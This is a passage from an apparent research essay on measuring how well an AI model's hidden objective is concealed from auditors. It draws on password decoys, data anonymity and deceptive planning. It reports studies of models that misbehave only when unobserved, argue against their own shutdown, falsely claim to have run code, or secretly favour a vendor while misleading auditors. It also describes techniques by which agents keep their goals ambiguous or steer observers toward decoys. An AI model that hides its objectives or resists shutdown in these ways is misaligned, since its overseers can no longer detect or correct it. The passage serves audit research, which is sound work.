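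Möser and colleagues also designed a safeguard for when the decoys are poor. It puts coins of nearly the same age into small groups, and a payment that lists one coin from a group must list the whole group. With groups of two, the real coin is always listed with another of nearly the same age, so age alone never gives an observer better than even odds of identifying the real coin. The safeguard reduces anonymity when the decoys are already reasonably good. For lists of eight coins, it lowers the effective number from 6.1 to 5.4 when the mismatch in ages is moderate, but raises it from 1 to 2 when the mismatch is the worst possible.

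In the shopping example, the equivalent would be to add a decoy objective of loyalty to vendor W, a company similar to V in size and reputation. Someone who guesses that a shopping assistant serves a vendor would then still have to choose between V and W.

### Choosing the true objective by lot

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed that a website store 19 decoy passwords, called honeywords, alongside each user's real one. A thief who stole and decoded the password file would have to choose among 20 passwords for each user, and trying a decoy would set off an alarm. Juels and Rivest call a method of making the list ε-flat if the best possible thief picks the real password with probability ε. With 20 passwords, the ideal ε is 1/20. The functional size against that thief is 1/ε.

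This ideal is hard to reach because people choose passwords in recognisable ways. If the website makes decoys by changing the last few letters, a thief who sees "57*flavors" next to "57*flavrbn" and "57*flavctz" will know which one a person chose. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, tested four of the proposed methods on 104 million real passwords, varying what the thief knew.

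| What the thief uses | Right on the first guess | Functional size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ideal decoys) | 5% | 20 |
| How common each password is | 29–33% | 3.1–3.4 |
| Better models of how people make passwords | 34–49% | 2.0–2.9 |
| The victim's personal details, such as name and birthday | 57–68% | 1.5–1.8 |

A list's functional size therefore depends on who is guessing. For an audit, the blind guessers should know everything the auditor knows, including who built the model and what that company sells, except what the auditor learned from the model itself. Otherwise the test will count the auditor's background knowledge as information the model revealed.

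Even well-informed guessers may overlook a clue. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that experiments with particular attackers can overestimate security because a better attack might exist, so it derives how well the strongest possible attacker would do. It also finds that bringing the overall difference between two distributions below a modest limit can take millions of sample passwords. Nobody has millions of real hidden objectives to learn from. A panel of blind guessers can therefore show that a list is bad, but passing that test doesn't prove the list is good.

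Juels and Rivest describe one method that avoids the difficulty. The website makes a list of 20 passwords, in any way it likes, and then picks one at random as the real one. The list cannot contain a clue to the choice because it existed beforehand. Researchers who build test models could do the same by writing eight objectives, picking one at random and training the model to have it. Over many draws, no blind guesser could be right more than an eighth of the time. An auditor who knew about the draw would have to treat even an implausible objective, such as restoring the Habsburg monarchy, as a serious candidate. Das and colleagues' random division of the training data works on the same principle.

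Researchers have to keep the objective they draw, even if training fails to instil it. Some objectives are harder to instil than others, so if researchers discard the models in which training failed, guessers can do better than chance by favouring the easy ones. Drawing from a list also cannot help when a model acquired its objective by accident, so researchers then have to find decoys that are as plausible as the true objective.

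### Close and distant rivals

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced an audit technique that tests one candidate at a time. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model already inclined towards the behaviour should need fewer parameters to learn it. The score is the strength of the behaviour after this limited training, divided by its strength after training all of the trainable parameters. A score of 1 means that limited training produced the behaviour as strongly as full training did.

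Kane and colleagues built five models, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. The behaviours were agreeing with flawed reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, recommending tempting quick fixes, arguing against its own shutdown, and leaving tasks unfinished. Ten ways of pressing the models to confess had failed to distinguish them from innocent versions. The researchers then trained every model on examples of every behaviour, which made 25 combinations. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, four of the five models learned their own behaviour almost as fully as when all the parameters were trained, but learned the other behaviours much less well. All five models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so. Kane and colleagues suspect the format was responsible, because these examples involve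 working through lists and the others are ordinary prose.

This is a good set of decoys. Each behaviour is true of one model and false of the other four, so someone who always named the same behaviour would be right about exactly one of the five models. Three of the behaviours are also fairly easy to mistake for one another, since agreeing with bad arguments, ignoring risks and recommending quick fixes can all please the user in the short term.

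The researchers next tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that can express apparent distress over a long conversation. For comparison, they trained it to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, the score was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Before any training, a judge rated Gemma's distress at 15 out of 100 and the other behaviours at 0, but this explains only part of the difference. Limited training raised the distress rating to 35 and full training raised it to 39, so limited training produced about 83% of the improvement.

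The Greek and bird decoys are very different from distress. They show that Gemma does not learn just any behaviour with so few parameters, but they don't rule out that its hidden tendency is something similar to distress, such as apologising constantly or correcting itself at length. Self-correction matters here because the training examples of distress are full of false starts, wrong answers and broken formatting, so a model that rambles without seeming upset might also learn from them quickly.

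Kane and colleagues also tested whether distress is simply easy for every model to learn. They trained two models not known for distress, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1, on the same examples. With up to 25% of the parameters, neither came close to the level of distress it reached with all of them, which ruled out that explanation. These models serve as a control for the technique, as a blind guesser does for a human auditor. The technique does not depend on how plausible a candidate sounds, but it could favour behaviours that are easy to learn, and testing a model without the hidden behaviour would reveal that bias.

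The last test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier automated search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users in anger (after roughly a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (after roughly 920,000). The new technique's results matched the search's. With 5% of the parameters, false claims of running code scored 0.64, while the two controls, anger and drug recommendations, scored 0.00. Anger first appeared at 10% of the parameters and drug recommendations at 15%.

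These controls are more plausible than Greek and birds, because an auditor might reasonably worry about either. But a blind guesser who knows anything about chatbots would surely choose the invented code execution. Developers train models hard against abusing users and promoting drugs, so those behaviours may also take more parameters to learn in any model. Repeating the test on a model that never pretends to run code would have settled this, but Kane and colleagues did not do so. False claims to have searched the web, opened a file or checked a calculation would have been closer decoys. The result is evidence that Qwen is more inclined to invent code execution than to rage at users, but without those decoys it does not show whether the tendency is limited to code.

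Decoys close to the true objective may be hard to tell apart from it. The technique also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviours. For the model that protects animals, the examples replaced meat dishes with vegan ones. For the model that invents citations, they added a wrong author to a real paper. This tolerance helps an auditor who has only a rough suspicion, but it also means that a similar decoy might score as highly as the true objective. Kane and colleagues say they do not know how similar the examples need to be, and they have not measured how often the technique gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

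### Decoys that are too similar

Decoys can also be too similar to the true objective. A line-up of identical twins would pass the mock-witness test perfectly but be useless, because even someone who had seen the crime could not choose between them. Similarly, blind guessers cannot tell an assistant that favours vendor V from one that favours V slightly more at weekends, and an auditor with months of transcripts might not be able to either. If the auditor splits the probability evenly between the two, the objective looks well hidden even though the auditor knows almost everything about it.

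It is mostly an advantage for decoy passwords to resemble the real one, because the owner already knows the real password and only a thief has to choose. Juels and Rivest still suggest making the decoys differ from it by more than one typing mistake, so that owners do not set off the alarm by accident. In an audit, the auditor should be unable to tell the decoys from the true objective without the model, but able to do so with enough evidence from it.

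Researchers can test the second requirement by training a separate model to pursue each decoy objective, as Kane and colleagues in effect did with their five behaviours. The researchers would then show a judge many conversations in which two of the models openly pursue their objectives, and ask which model is which. If the judge cannot tell, the two objectives should not count as separate candidates.

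Some candidates can be told apart, but doing so isn't useful. An audit doesn't need to distinguish a preference for V's headphones from a preference for V's laptops if the developer would retrain the assistant in the same way for either. Loyalty to V and loyalty to W are equally believable, but they are worth distinguishing because they benefit different companies and would lead an investigation to different people. The secret-loyalty audit used rivals of this kind when it replaced the true politician with four others.

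## Agents that keep k possible goals open

In the audits described so far, researchers chose the decoys. An AI agent can also create its own decoys by acting in ways that fit several goals. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for robots and software, have studied how an agent can do this deliberately. Their central measure closely resembles k-anonymity, a standard for releasing medical and other personal data.

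### k-anonymity

A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 people, with the names removed. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how easily an outsider could match a name to a record. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the list of voters in Cambridge, where the state's governor lived. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postcode area. The medical records included the same three details, so Sweeney could identify his.

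A table is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on the identifying attributes. The data holder usually achieves this by making those attributes less precise. In Sweeney's example of 11 patients, the table gives the year of birth instead of the date and only part of the postcode. Every patient then matches at least one other on race, birth year, sex and partial postcode, so the table is 2-anonymous.

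The guarantee covers only the attributes that the data holder expected outsiders to look up. It can also fail when someone combines two releases. In Sweeney's example, two tables are each 2-anonymous, but a reader can identify individual patients by matching rows on the illnesses that both tables list. Indistinguishable records can also have the same sensitive value. Two women in the table of 11 can't be told apart, but both have hypertension, so their diagnosis is still exposed. A later standard called l-diversity addresses this problem.

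### Plans that fit several goals

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, apply a similar requirement to goals. An agent has one true goal and n − 1 decoys. The observer knows all n goals, the starting position and what each action does, but not which goal is the true one. The observer's sensors are limited, so different actions can look the same.

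After each observation, the observer works out every state the world could now be in, given the states that were possible before and the actions that would have produced that observation. When the agent has finished, the observer counts the goals that at least one of the remaining states would satisfy. A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and this count is at least k. The planner searches for such a plan by tracking both the real state and the states the observer considers possible. If it cannot find a plan that keeps one set of k − 1 decoys open, it tries another set.

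Suppose a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid. A sensor reports whether each step was vertical or horizontal, but not its direction. The robot's true goal is West, and there are three decoys.

| Goal | Position relative to the start | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| West (true) | Two left, two up | 4 steps |
| East | Two right, two up | 4 steps |
| Middle | Two up | 2 steps |
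| North | Four up | 4 steps |

The robot goes up, left, left, up. After the first step, the observer knows where it is, because it could not have gone down from the bottom row. After the two horizontal steps, it could be two columns to the left, two to the right, or back in its starting column. The last step could have been up or down, which leaves six possible squares. Three of them are the possible goals West, East and Middle, so the plan is 3-ambiguous.

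North is ruled out because it needs four vertical steps. The robot can keep it open by going up, up, up, left, left, down, which also ends at West. All four goals then remain possible, but the route is two steps longer. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that extra steps were needed in their own examples. A robot arm that could stack one block on another in six moves took 12 to leave three goals possible.

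They also demonstrated a 2-ambiguous plan on a physical robot that was adding sugar to a cup. The robot asked the observer to stir, and picked up an unlabelled container while the observer was distracted. The observer could tell that the robot had added an ingredient but not whether it was sugar or salt.

### Rerunning the planner

The guarantee depends on the observer having no access to the planner. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an observer with access can run the planner once for each candidate, treating that candidate as the true goal, and check which runs produce the same observations as the robot did.

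In the grid, the sensor reported vertical, horizontal, horizontal, vertical. Suppose the planner would have sent the robot left, right, up, up if the goal were Middle. The sensor would then have reported the horizontal steps first, so the observer can rule out Middle. If the planner's route to East would also have produced a different order, only West remains, even though the observations were consistent with all three goals.

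Sreedharan and colleagues repair this by adding chance:

1. Choose a random set of k goals that includes the true one.
2. Pick one goal from the set at random and compute a k-ambiguous plan for it.
3. Find a plan that reaches the true goal but looks the same to the observer, and carry out that plan.

If the set is West, East and Middle, and the draw picks Middle, the planner returns left, right, up, up. The robot instead goes left, left, up, up, which reaches West and produces the same sensor readings. An observer who reruns the planner will find that Middle fits, but this shows only which goal the draw picked. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent.

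This bound requires the goals to be equally likely beforehand, as well as independence. Sreedharan and colleagues state both conditions when they prove a similar result for two observers, but only independence here. The repair stops the robot's behaviour from revealing its goal, but it doesn't make an implausible decoy more plausible. If the observer initially thinks West is eight times as likely as either East or Middle, they will still think so after seeing the randomised plan, and will give West a probability of 80% instead of a third.

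The concealment can also weaken if the robot makes the same trip many times and draws a new set each time. West will be in every set and each decoy will eventually be missing from one, so an observer who compares the sets can identify West as the real goal. For repeated data releases, Sweeney recommends basing each new table on the one already released, which suggests that the robot should keep its original set.

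### Possible and probable goals

Counting consistent goals treats each goal as either possible or impossible. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) survey this research in *Explicability?* and contrast this approach with models in which the observer expects the agent to act efficiently and therefore considers some goals more probable than others.

Suppose the observer in the grid initially considers the four goals equally likely and doesn't know about any attempt to hide the robot's goal. For each goal, the observer counts the steps the robot would have wasted if that were its destination, and gives the goal a weight of e^(−n), where n is the number of wasted steps. A goal with no wasted steps gets a weight of 1, and one with two gets about 0.14.

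| Goal | Probability after the four-step plan | Probability after the six-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| West (true) | 47% | 32% |
| East | 47% | 32% |
| Middle | 6% | 4% |
| North | 0% | 32% |
| Goals still possible (k) | 3 | 4 |
| Effective set size (from entropy) | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Middle is possible under both plans but unlikely, since a robot going there could have stopped after two steps. The observer therefore has a better than 1/k chance of guessing West in both cases. The gap is wider for the shopping assistant, whose auditor gives the true objective a probability of 1/2, compared with a 1/k of 1/8.

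### Ambiguity in reinforcement learning

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built agents that take these probabilities into account. In reinforcement learning, a reward function determines how much reward each outcome earns, so it defines the agent's goal. The observer has a list of possible reward functions, one of which is real, and updates their probabilities by the rule

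P(r | observations) ∝ P(r) × exp(−shortfall under r).

The shortfall is the expected reward the agent would have given up so far if r were its real reward function. In the grid, it is the number of wasted steps.

Before each move, the agent considers the actions that bring it closer to its real goal. It calculates what the observer's probabilities would be after each action and picks the one that gives those probabilities the highest entropy. The calculation excludes any decoy that the action would move the agent away from. Without this rule, the agent zigzagged while trying to keep every destination plausible.

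The researchers compared this ambiguous agent with an honest one and with two "irrational" agents, which were partly rewarded for moves that made little sense for any goal. They tested all four agents on 40 maps with three or five possible destinations and on ten layouts of the game Pac-Man. A simple program that did not account for deception estimated the probability of each goal along the way. On average, it rated the honest agent's real goal 24 percentage points above the most likely decoy. The lead was 16 points for the ambiguous agent, only a third smaller, and 13 points and 1 point for the two irrational ones. The more irrational agent hid its goal better, but some of its routes were over four times as long as the honest agent's.

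Liu and colleagues also showed routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people did little better than chance with any of the agents, including the honest one. After three-quarters of the route on maps with three destinations, they were better at identifying the ambiguous agent's goal than the honest agent's, but the difference was under three points and probably noise. The deceptive agents hid their goals better on maps with five destinations. People tended to suspect the honest agent of deception early on, so an observer's uncertainty does not always come from the agent's behavior.

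In related work, *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains agents to keep an observer uncertain about their progress on a task. It too reports a tradeoff, with the agents earning less reward as the observer's uncertainty rose.

### Staying ambiguous or pointing to a decoy

An agent can also try to make the observer believe in a specific wrong goal. Writers on deception call this "simulation" and hiding the truth "dissimulation", although Chakraborti and colleagues swap the terms. The difference matters for measurement because an ambiguous agent raises the entropy of the observer's beliefs about its goal, while an agent that points to a decoy lowers it. The shopping assistant did the latter when it convinced its auditor that it was pursuing flattery.

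The better strategy depends on what the observer can see. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned routes for a simulated robot watched by friendly and hostile observers, each of whom could see only part of the area. Their legibility score is the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the route. The robot should score high with friendly observers and low with hostile ones.

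| Situation | Route | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile observer | Straight | – | 0.44 |
| | Towards a decoy | – | 0.27 |
| | "Ambiguous" | – | 0 |
| Overlapping views | Straight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| | Towards a decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | "Ambiguous" | 0.54 | 0 |
| Goals in opposite directions | Straight | – | 0.68 |
| | Towards a decoy | – | 0.23 |

The scores exaggerate the "ambiguous" route's large lead in the first two situations. The planner implements this strategy by avoiding the hostile observer's field of view, and the observer never saw the robot. By convention, the score then counts the probability of the true goal as zero, but an observer who saw nothing would keep the probabilities they started with.

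When the goals lay in opposite directions and the robot could not avoid being seen, only the decoy route helped. For several steps, the observer was almost certain that the robot was heading for the decoy, and its guess switched to the true goal only about three-quarters of the way through.

Something very similar to the avoidance strategy can happen in audits. If a model's objective affects its behaviour only in rare situations, the auditor may see nothing relevant. The objective then remains anonymous, though the model may not have hidden it, and the auditor might identify it at once if one of those situations came up.

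The same behaviour can also be clear to one observer and ambiguous to another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) requires a plan to leave an enemy with at least k possible goals and a friend with at most j. In its example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four. An enemy who cannot tell the packages apart has six possible pairs to consider, whichever ones the truck loads. A friend can see which factory each package came from, so if the truck loads both packages at A, the friend knows which pair it is delivering. If it loads one at each factory, the friend has four possible pairs.

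### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define a measure of how much behaviour reveals about a goal. They developed it to study how much power people keep when AI systems assist them, so in their setting a human has the goal and a robot does not know it. Goal revelation is

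Rev = H(goal) − H(goal | behaviour),

the observer's entropy before seeing the behaviour minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely goals, the observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If 2 bits remain on average, the behaviour has revealed 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the remaining uncertainty into two parts. One part arises because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two distinguishable behaviours, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal. The other part arises because different behaviours can lead to outcomes that look alike. This split is useful for audits because only the second part leaves room for hiding. If two candidate objectives would make a model act identically, the model does not have to hide anything.

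Even the second part can be large when nobody is hiding anything. In one of their simulations, a person had one of five goals and always chose the action most likely to achieve it, but the outcomes were partly random. Seeing the outcomes removed an average of 0.50 of the observer's initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty, leaving almost four-fifths of it. Of the remainder, 0.14 bits came from goals that led to the same action and 1.69 bits from the randomness of the outcomes. Low revelation in an audit is therefore not evidence of concealment without a comparison, such as the same measure for a model that pursues its objective openly.

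Goal revelation also doesn't depend on whether the behaviour achieves the goal. Suppose a faulty interface swaps two goals, so that pursuing either one produces the outcome meant for the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal just as well, even though the user never gets what they want. This is an advantage for audits, since an auditor can learn a model's objective from its failed attempts. However, the measure assumes an ideal observer who knows how each goal affects behaviour, so a real auditor may learn much less.

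### From planners to language models

These planners start with a finite list of goals and a model of what the observer can see. A language model under audit has neither, because the auditor may think of objectives that no one listed and may use a method that did not exist when the model was trained.

Most observers in this research also only watch. All the work that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed in 2018 assumed such an observer, and so does *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026). Yammanuru and colleagues assume that each observer's field of view is fixed and known to the robot. They note that an observer who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it, which is the problem named in the title of *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026). An auditor, by contrast, decides what to ask next and can put the model in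 situations where two objectives would lead to different behaviour.

AuditBench suggests that hiding an objective from one observer may transfer poorly to another. Its models had learned not to confess in conversation, but the auditing agent did much better when it had them continue plain text instead. Their training removed confessions, which are evidence for the true objective, but did not teach the models to act as if they had one of the other objectives, which is what the planners do. No study appears to have trained a language model to keep a chosen number of objectives plausible.

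Counting consistent candidates works even less well for language models than for robots. A robot that has taken two steps cannot be four squares away, so an observer can rule out some goals for certain. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an auditor can rarely rule out any objective for certain from a transcript, and k would stay close to the number of candidates however much the auditor learned.

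The rerun attack carries over if the auditor has the original model and the training method. The auditor could then train one copy for each candidate objective and compare the copies with the model under audit. Training is less exact than planning, so the auditor would look for the closest match instead of an identical one. Two copies with the same objective might differ by chance, so the auditor would need several copies per candidate to know how close a match should be.

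## Candidates that overlap or share the same harm

A robot that keeps four destinations open hides little if all four are rooms in the same building. The same problem arises in the shopping assistant's audit, where the auditor gives a probability of only 1/2 to the true objective, favouring vendor V. The next two candidates are favouring V's parent group and steering customers towards more expensive products. All three are forms of commercial steering, with a combined probability of 7/8, so the auditor is fairly sure what kind of harm the assistant does without knowing its exact objective.

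### Identity and attributes

In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) distinguish two ways published data can expose someone. Identity disclosure links a person to a particular record. Attribute disclosure lets a reader infer something about the person more accurately than before, and it can happen even if nobody knows which record is theirs. Wagner and Eckhoff make a similar distinction for location services, where an attacker may want to learn who is at a known place or where a known person is. They advise choosing a measure that fits the secret being protected.

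By analogy, identity disclosure in an audit means finding out which candidate is the true objective. Attribute disclosure means learning something about that objective, such as whom it benefits or what harm it does.

Under k-anonymity, every record matches at least k − 1 others, but this protects only identity. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues show this in *ℓ-Diversity* with 12 invented hospital patients in groups of four.

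| Postcode | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | Under 30 | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 1485* | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| 130** | 30–39 | Cancer (4) |

In a homogeneity attack, Alice learns why her neighbour Bob is in hospital without identifying his record. He is 31 and lives in postcode 13053, so his record is one of the last four, and all four patients have cancer. In a background-knowledge attack, Alice uses what she already knows to infer the illness of her pen-friend Umeko, who is 21 and Japanese and lives in postcode 13068. Umeko must have either heart disease or a viral infection, and Alice concludes that it is the infection because she knows that heart disease is rare among Japanese people.

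Groups like Bob's can easily arise by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 patients in groups of five, where each patient has one of three conditions, unrelated to age or address. In about one group in 81, all five patients would have the same condition, which would reveal the condition of about 740 people.

Their remedy, l-diversity, requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The same 12 patients can be regrouped to satisfy it with l = 3.

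| Postcode | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1305* | 40 or under | Heart disease, viral infection, cancer (2) |
| 1485* | Over 40 | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| 1306* | 40 or under | Heart disease, viral infection, cancer (2) |

Bob could now have any of three conditions. Umeko almost certainly doesn't have heart disease, but Alice can't tell whether she has cancer or an infection. In general, an attacker has to rule out l − 1 values to be certain, so the hospital gets some protection even without knowing what the attacker knows.

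One version of the standard counts conditions as "well-represented" if their entropy is at least log2 l. Each group here has an entropy of 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally common conditions. This is the effective set size, calculated for conditions instead of people.

### Diverse values that still give something away

Li and colleagues describe two attacks that l-diversity does not stop. One, the skewness attack, works when some values are much rarer than others. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus.

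| Group | Share positive | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 0.08 |
| Half positive, half negative | 50% | 1.00 |
| 49 positive, 1 negative | 98% | 0.14 |
| 1 positive, 49 negative | 2% | 0.14 |

The evenly split group is as diverse as two values allow, but learning that someone is in it raises the estimated chance that they are positive from 1% to 50%. The last two groups are equally diverse, but a member of one is much more likely to be positive than a member of the other.

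The similarity attack works when the values differ but mean nearly the same thing. The top row below has three different salaries and three different diseases, so it satisfies l-diversity with l = 3. But a reader who knows that Bob is in this group learns that he is badly paid and has a stomach complaint.

| Group | Salaries | Diseases | Salary distance | Disease distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before regrouping | 3K, 4K, 5K | Gastric ulcer, gastritis, stomach cancer | 0.375 | 0.5 |
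| After regrouping | 3K, 5K, 9K | Gastric ulcer, stomach cancer, pneumonia | 0.167 | 0.278 |

The distances come from t-closeness, the standard that Li and colleagues propose instead. It requires the distribution of values in each group to be at a distance of at most t from the distribution in the whole table. They use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. Work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

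The whole table contains nine salaries from 3K to 11K, and neighbouring salaries are 1/8 apart. Spreading the group with 3K, 4K and 5K over all nine salaries takes 27 steps of 1/8, each moving 1/9 of the total, for a distance of 0.375. For diseases, the distance depends on a classification. Flu is 1/3 from bronchitis and 1 from stomach cancer, the maximum distance.

To find out how common the similarity attack might be, Li and colleagues sorted 14 occupations in US census data into three broad kinds. They generated every minimally generalised table that satisfied entropy l-diversity with l = 2. In 13 of the 21 tables, at least one group contained only occupations of one kind.

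Li and colleagues accept that readers will learn how common each disease is, because that is the purpose of publishing the data, and try to limit only what readers learn about individuals beyond that. An audit can closely match their comparison of Bob's group with the whole table by comparing the auditor's posterior with the blind guesser's probabilities.

The distance itself is less suitable for audits because, as Li and colleagues point out, a rise from 1% to 11% counts the same as a rise from 40% to 50%. If an auditor's suspicion of sabotage rose from 1% to 11%, the developer would want to know that it had grown elevenfold.

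### Half hidden, but nearly known

The shopping assistant is vulnerable to the similarity attack. To see how much entropy misses, suppose a second auditor ends up with the same eight probabilities but assigns some of them to different candidates.

| | Original auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 1/2 | A, favour vendor V | A, favour vendor V |
| Probability 1/4 | B, favour V's parent group | F, favour a political party |
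| Probability 1/8 | C, steer towards dearer products | G, weaken the code it writes |
| Probability 1/16 | D, lengthen conversations | D, lengthen conversations |
| Probability 1/64 each | E, F, G, H | B, C, E, H |
| Effective set size (entropy) | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of commercial steering | 88% | 53% |

The two auditors have the same set size, entropy, min-entropy and expected number of guesses. But the first could confidently advise the developer to stop the assistant from recommending products, while the second would also have to worry about politics and sabotage.

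Candidates can also overlap. An assistant that favours V's parent group also favours V. The candidates' probabilities can still add up to one if A means favouring V alone and B means favouring the whole group. But the probability that the assistant favours V at all is then 3/4, which is higher than the probability of any single candidate on the list.

### Splitting a candidate

Suppose the auditor replaces A with ten narrower objectives, one for each of V's product lines, and splits A's probability of 1/2 equally among them. Each narrower objective gets 1/20, and the list grows from 8 candidates to 17.

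| Measure | 8 candidates | 17 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | 8 | 17 |
| Effective set size (entropy) | 4 | 12.6 |
| Effective set size (min-entropy) | 2 | 4 |
| Expected guesses | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Most probable candidate | A (1/2) | B (1/4) |

Every measure has at least doubled, even though the assistant is no better at hiding its loyalty to V. Splitting a candidate of probability p into m equal variants adds p log2 m bits of entropy, which here is 1/2 × 3.32 = 1.66 bits.

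Min-entropy rises only from 1 bit to 2, and adding more variants of A would not raise it further, because B now has the highest probability. An auditor who has to name one candidate would also now wrongly name B.

Merging candidates has the opposite effect. If the auditor combines A, B and C into "commercial steering", six candidates remain and the effective set size from entropy falls to 1.7. The same knowledge can therefore give an effective set size of 1.7 or 12.6, depending on how the auditor groups the candidates.

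The calculation so far assumes that the auditor divides A's prior probability among its ten variants. If the auditor instead treats all 17 candidates as equally likely, the variants have a combined prior of 10/17, compared with A's original 1/8. If the evidence fits every variant as well as it fitted A, their combined posterior is 91% instead of 50%. The loyalty to V then looks more exposed even though the transcripts are the same, because a uniform prior depends on what the auditor counts as one candidate.

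Any count of candidates depends on how finely the list divides objectives, and that can vary even within one list. Using the same list to compare models therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. If the list contains ten political loyalties and one kind of flattery, a politically loyal model will tend to look better hidden than a flattering one, because the list has separate entries for the objectives most similar to its own.

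### Credit for a near answer

One remedy comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about a secret. Researchers in this field use a gain function g(w, x), which is the credit an attacker earns for giving answer w when the truth is x. The secret's g-vulnerability is the most credit that the attacker can expect:

V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x).

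If only the exact answer earns credit, V_g is the highest probability on the list and −log2 V_g is the min-entropy. Other gain functions can reward a near answer or an answer that names only the harm. Suppose that naming one commercial objective when another is true earns half credit. The auditor's best answer is still A, with an expected credit of

1/2 × 1 + (1/4 + 1/8) × 1/2 = 0.69.

The next table repeats the calculation after splitting A into ten variants, with 0.9 credit for naming the wrong variant. The last column is for a blind guesser who considers the original eight candidates equally likely.

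| What earns credit | Auditor, 8 candidates | Auditor, 17 candidates | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact objective | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The exact objective, with partial credit | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The kind of harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Splitting halves the credit for exact answers, hardly affects partial credit, and doesn't change the credit for naming the harm. The blind guesser also does better under the more generous rules, because three of the eight candidates are commercial. The auditor scores four times as high as the blind guesser for naming the exact objective, but only 2.3 times as high for naming the harm. A high score for naming the harm can therefore partly reflect how easy the harm is to guess.

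Gain functions can also penalize false accusations. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and silence scores 0. The shopping assistant's auditor then has an expected gain of 0 from naming vendor V and 3/4 from reporting commercial steering. Under this rule, the auditor should report the harm without specifying the exact objective.

A developer could give different credit for an answer that is too broad than for one that is too narrow. If the AI is loyal only to V, an auditor who names the parent group has still pointed the developer to V. If the AI is loyal to the whole group, an auditor who names only V has missed the other brands.

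### Counting near-duplicates once

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a community. Most of their measures rate six species of barnacle as highly as six completely different species, as Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain. They propose an effective number that takes similarity into account. Each pair of species i and j has a similarity Z_ij between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). If p_i is the share of species i, then

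(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

is the share of the community that resembles species i, with closer relatives counting for more. The effective number of species is

D = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q)),

where q controls how much weight common species get, like α in the Rényi entropy. When all similarities between different species are 0, D is the ordinary effective number. At q = 1 the formula needs a limit, which is 2 to the power of −Σ p_i log2 (Zp)_i.

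In an audit, candidates replace species, and the auditor's probabilities replace the species' shares. The following values use the partial credit numbers above as similarities: 1/2 between different commercial objectives, 0.9 between variants of A, and 0 otherwise.

| Effective number of candidates | 8 candidates | 17 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0, ignoring similarity | 8 | 17 |
| q = 0, with similarity | 6.4 | 6.5 |
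| q = 1, ignoring similarity | 4 | 12.6 |
| q = 1, with similarity | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| q = ∞, ignoring similarity | 2 | 4 |
| q = ∞, with similarity | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When similarity is included, splitting A barely changes the result. It would change nothing if the variants had a similarity of 1, because Leinster and Cobbold prove that merging identical species never changes the result. In a comparable example of theirs, biologists reclassify one species as two. The effective number at q = ∞ doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species are treated as totally different, but rises only to 1.75 if their similarity is 0.9.

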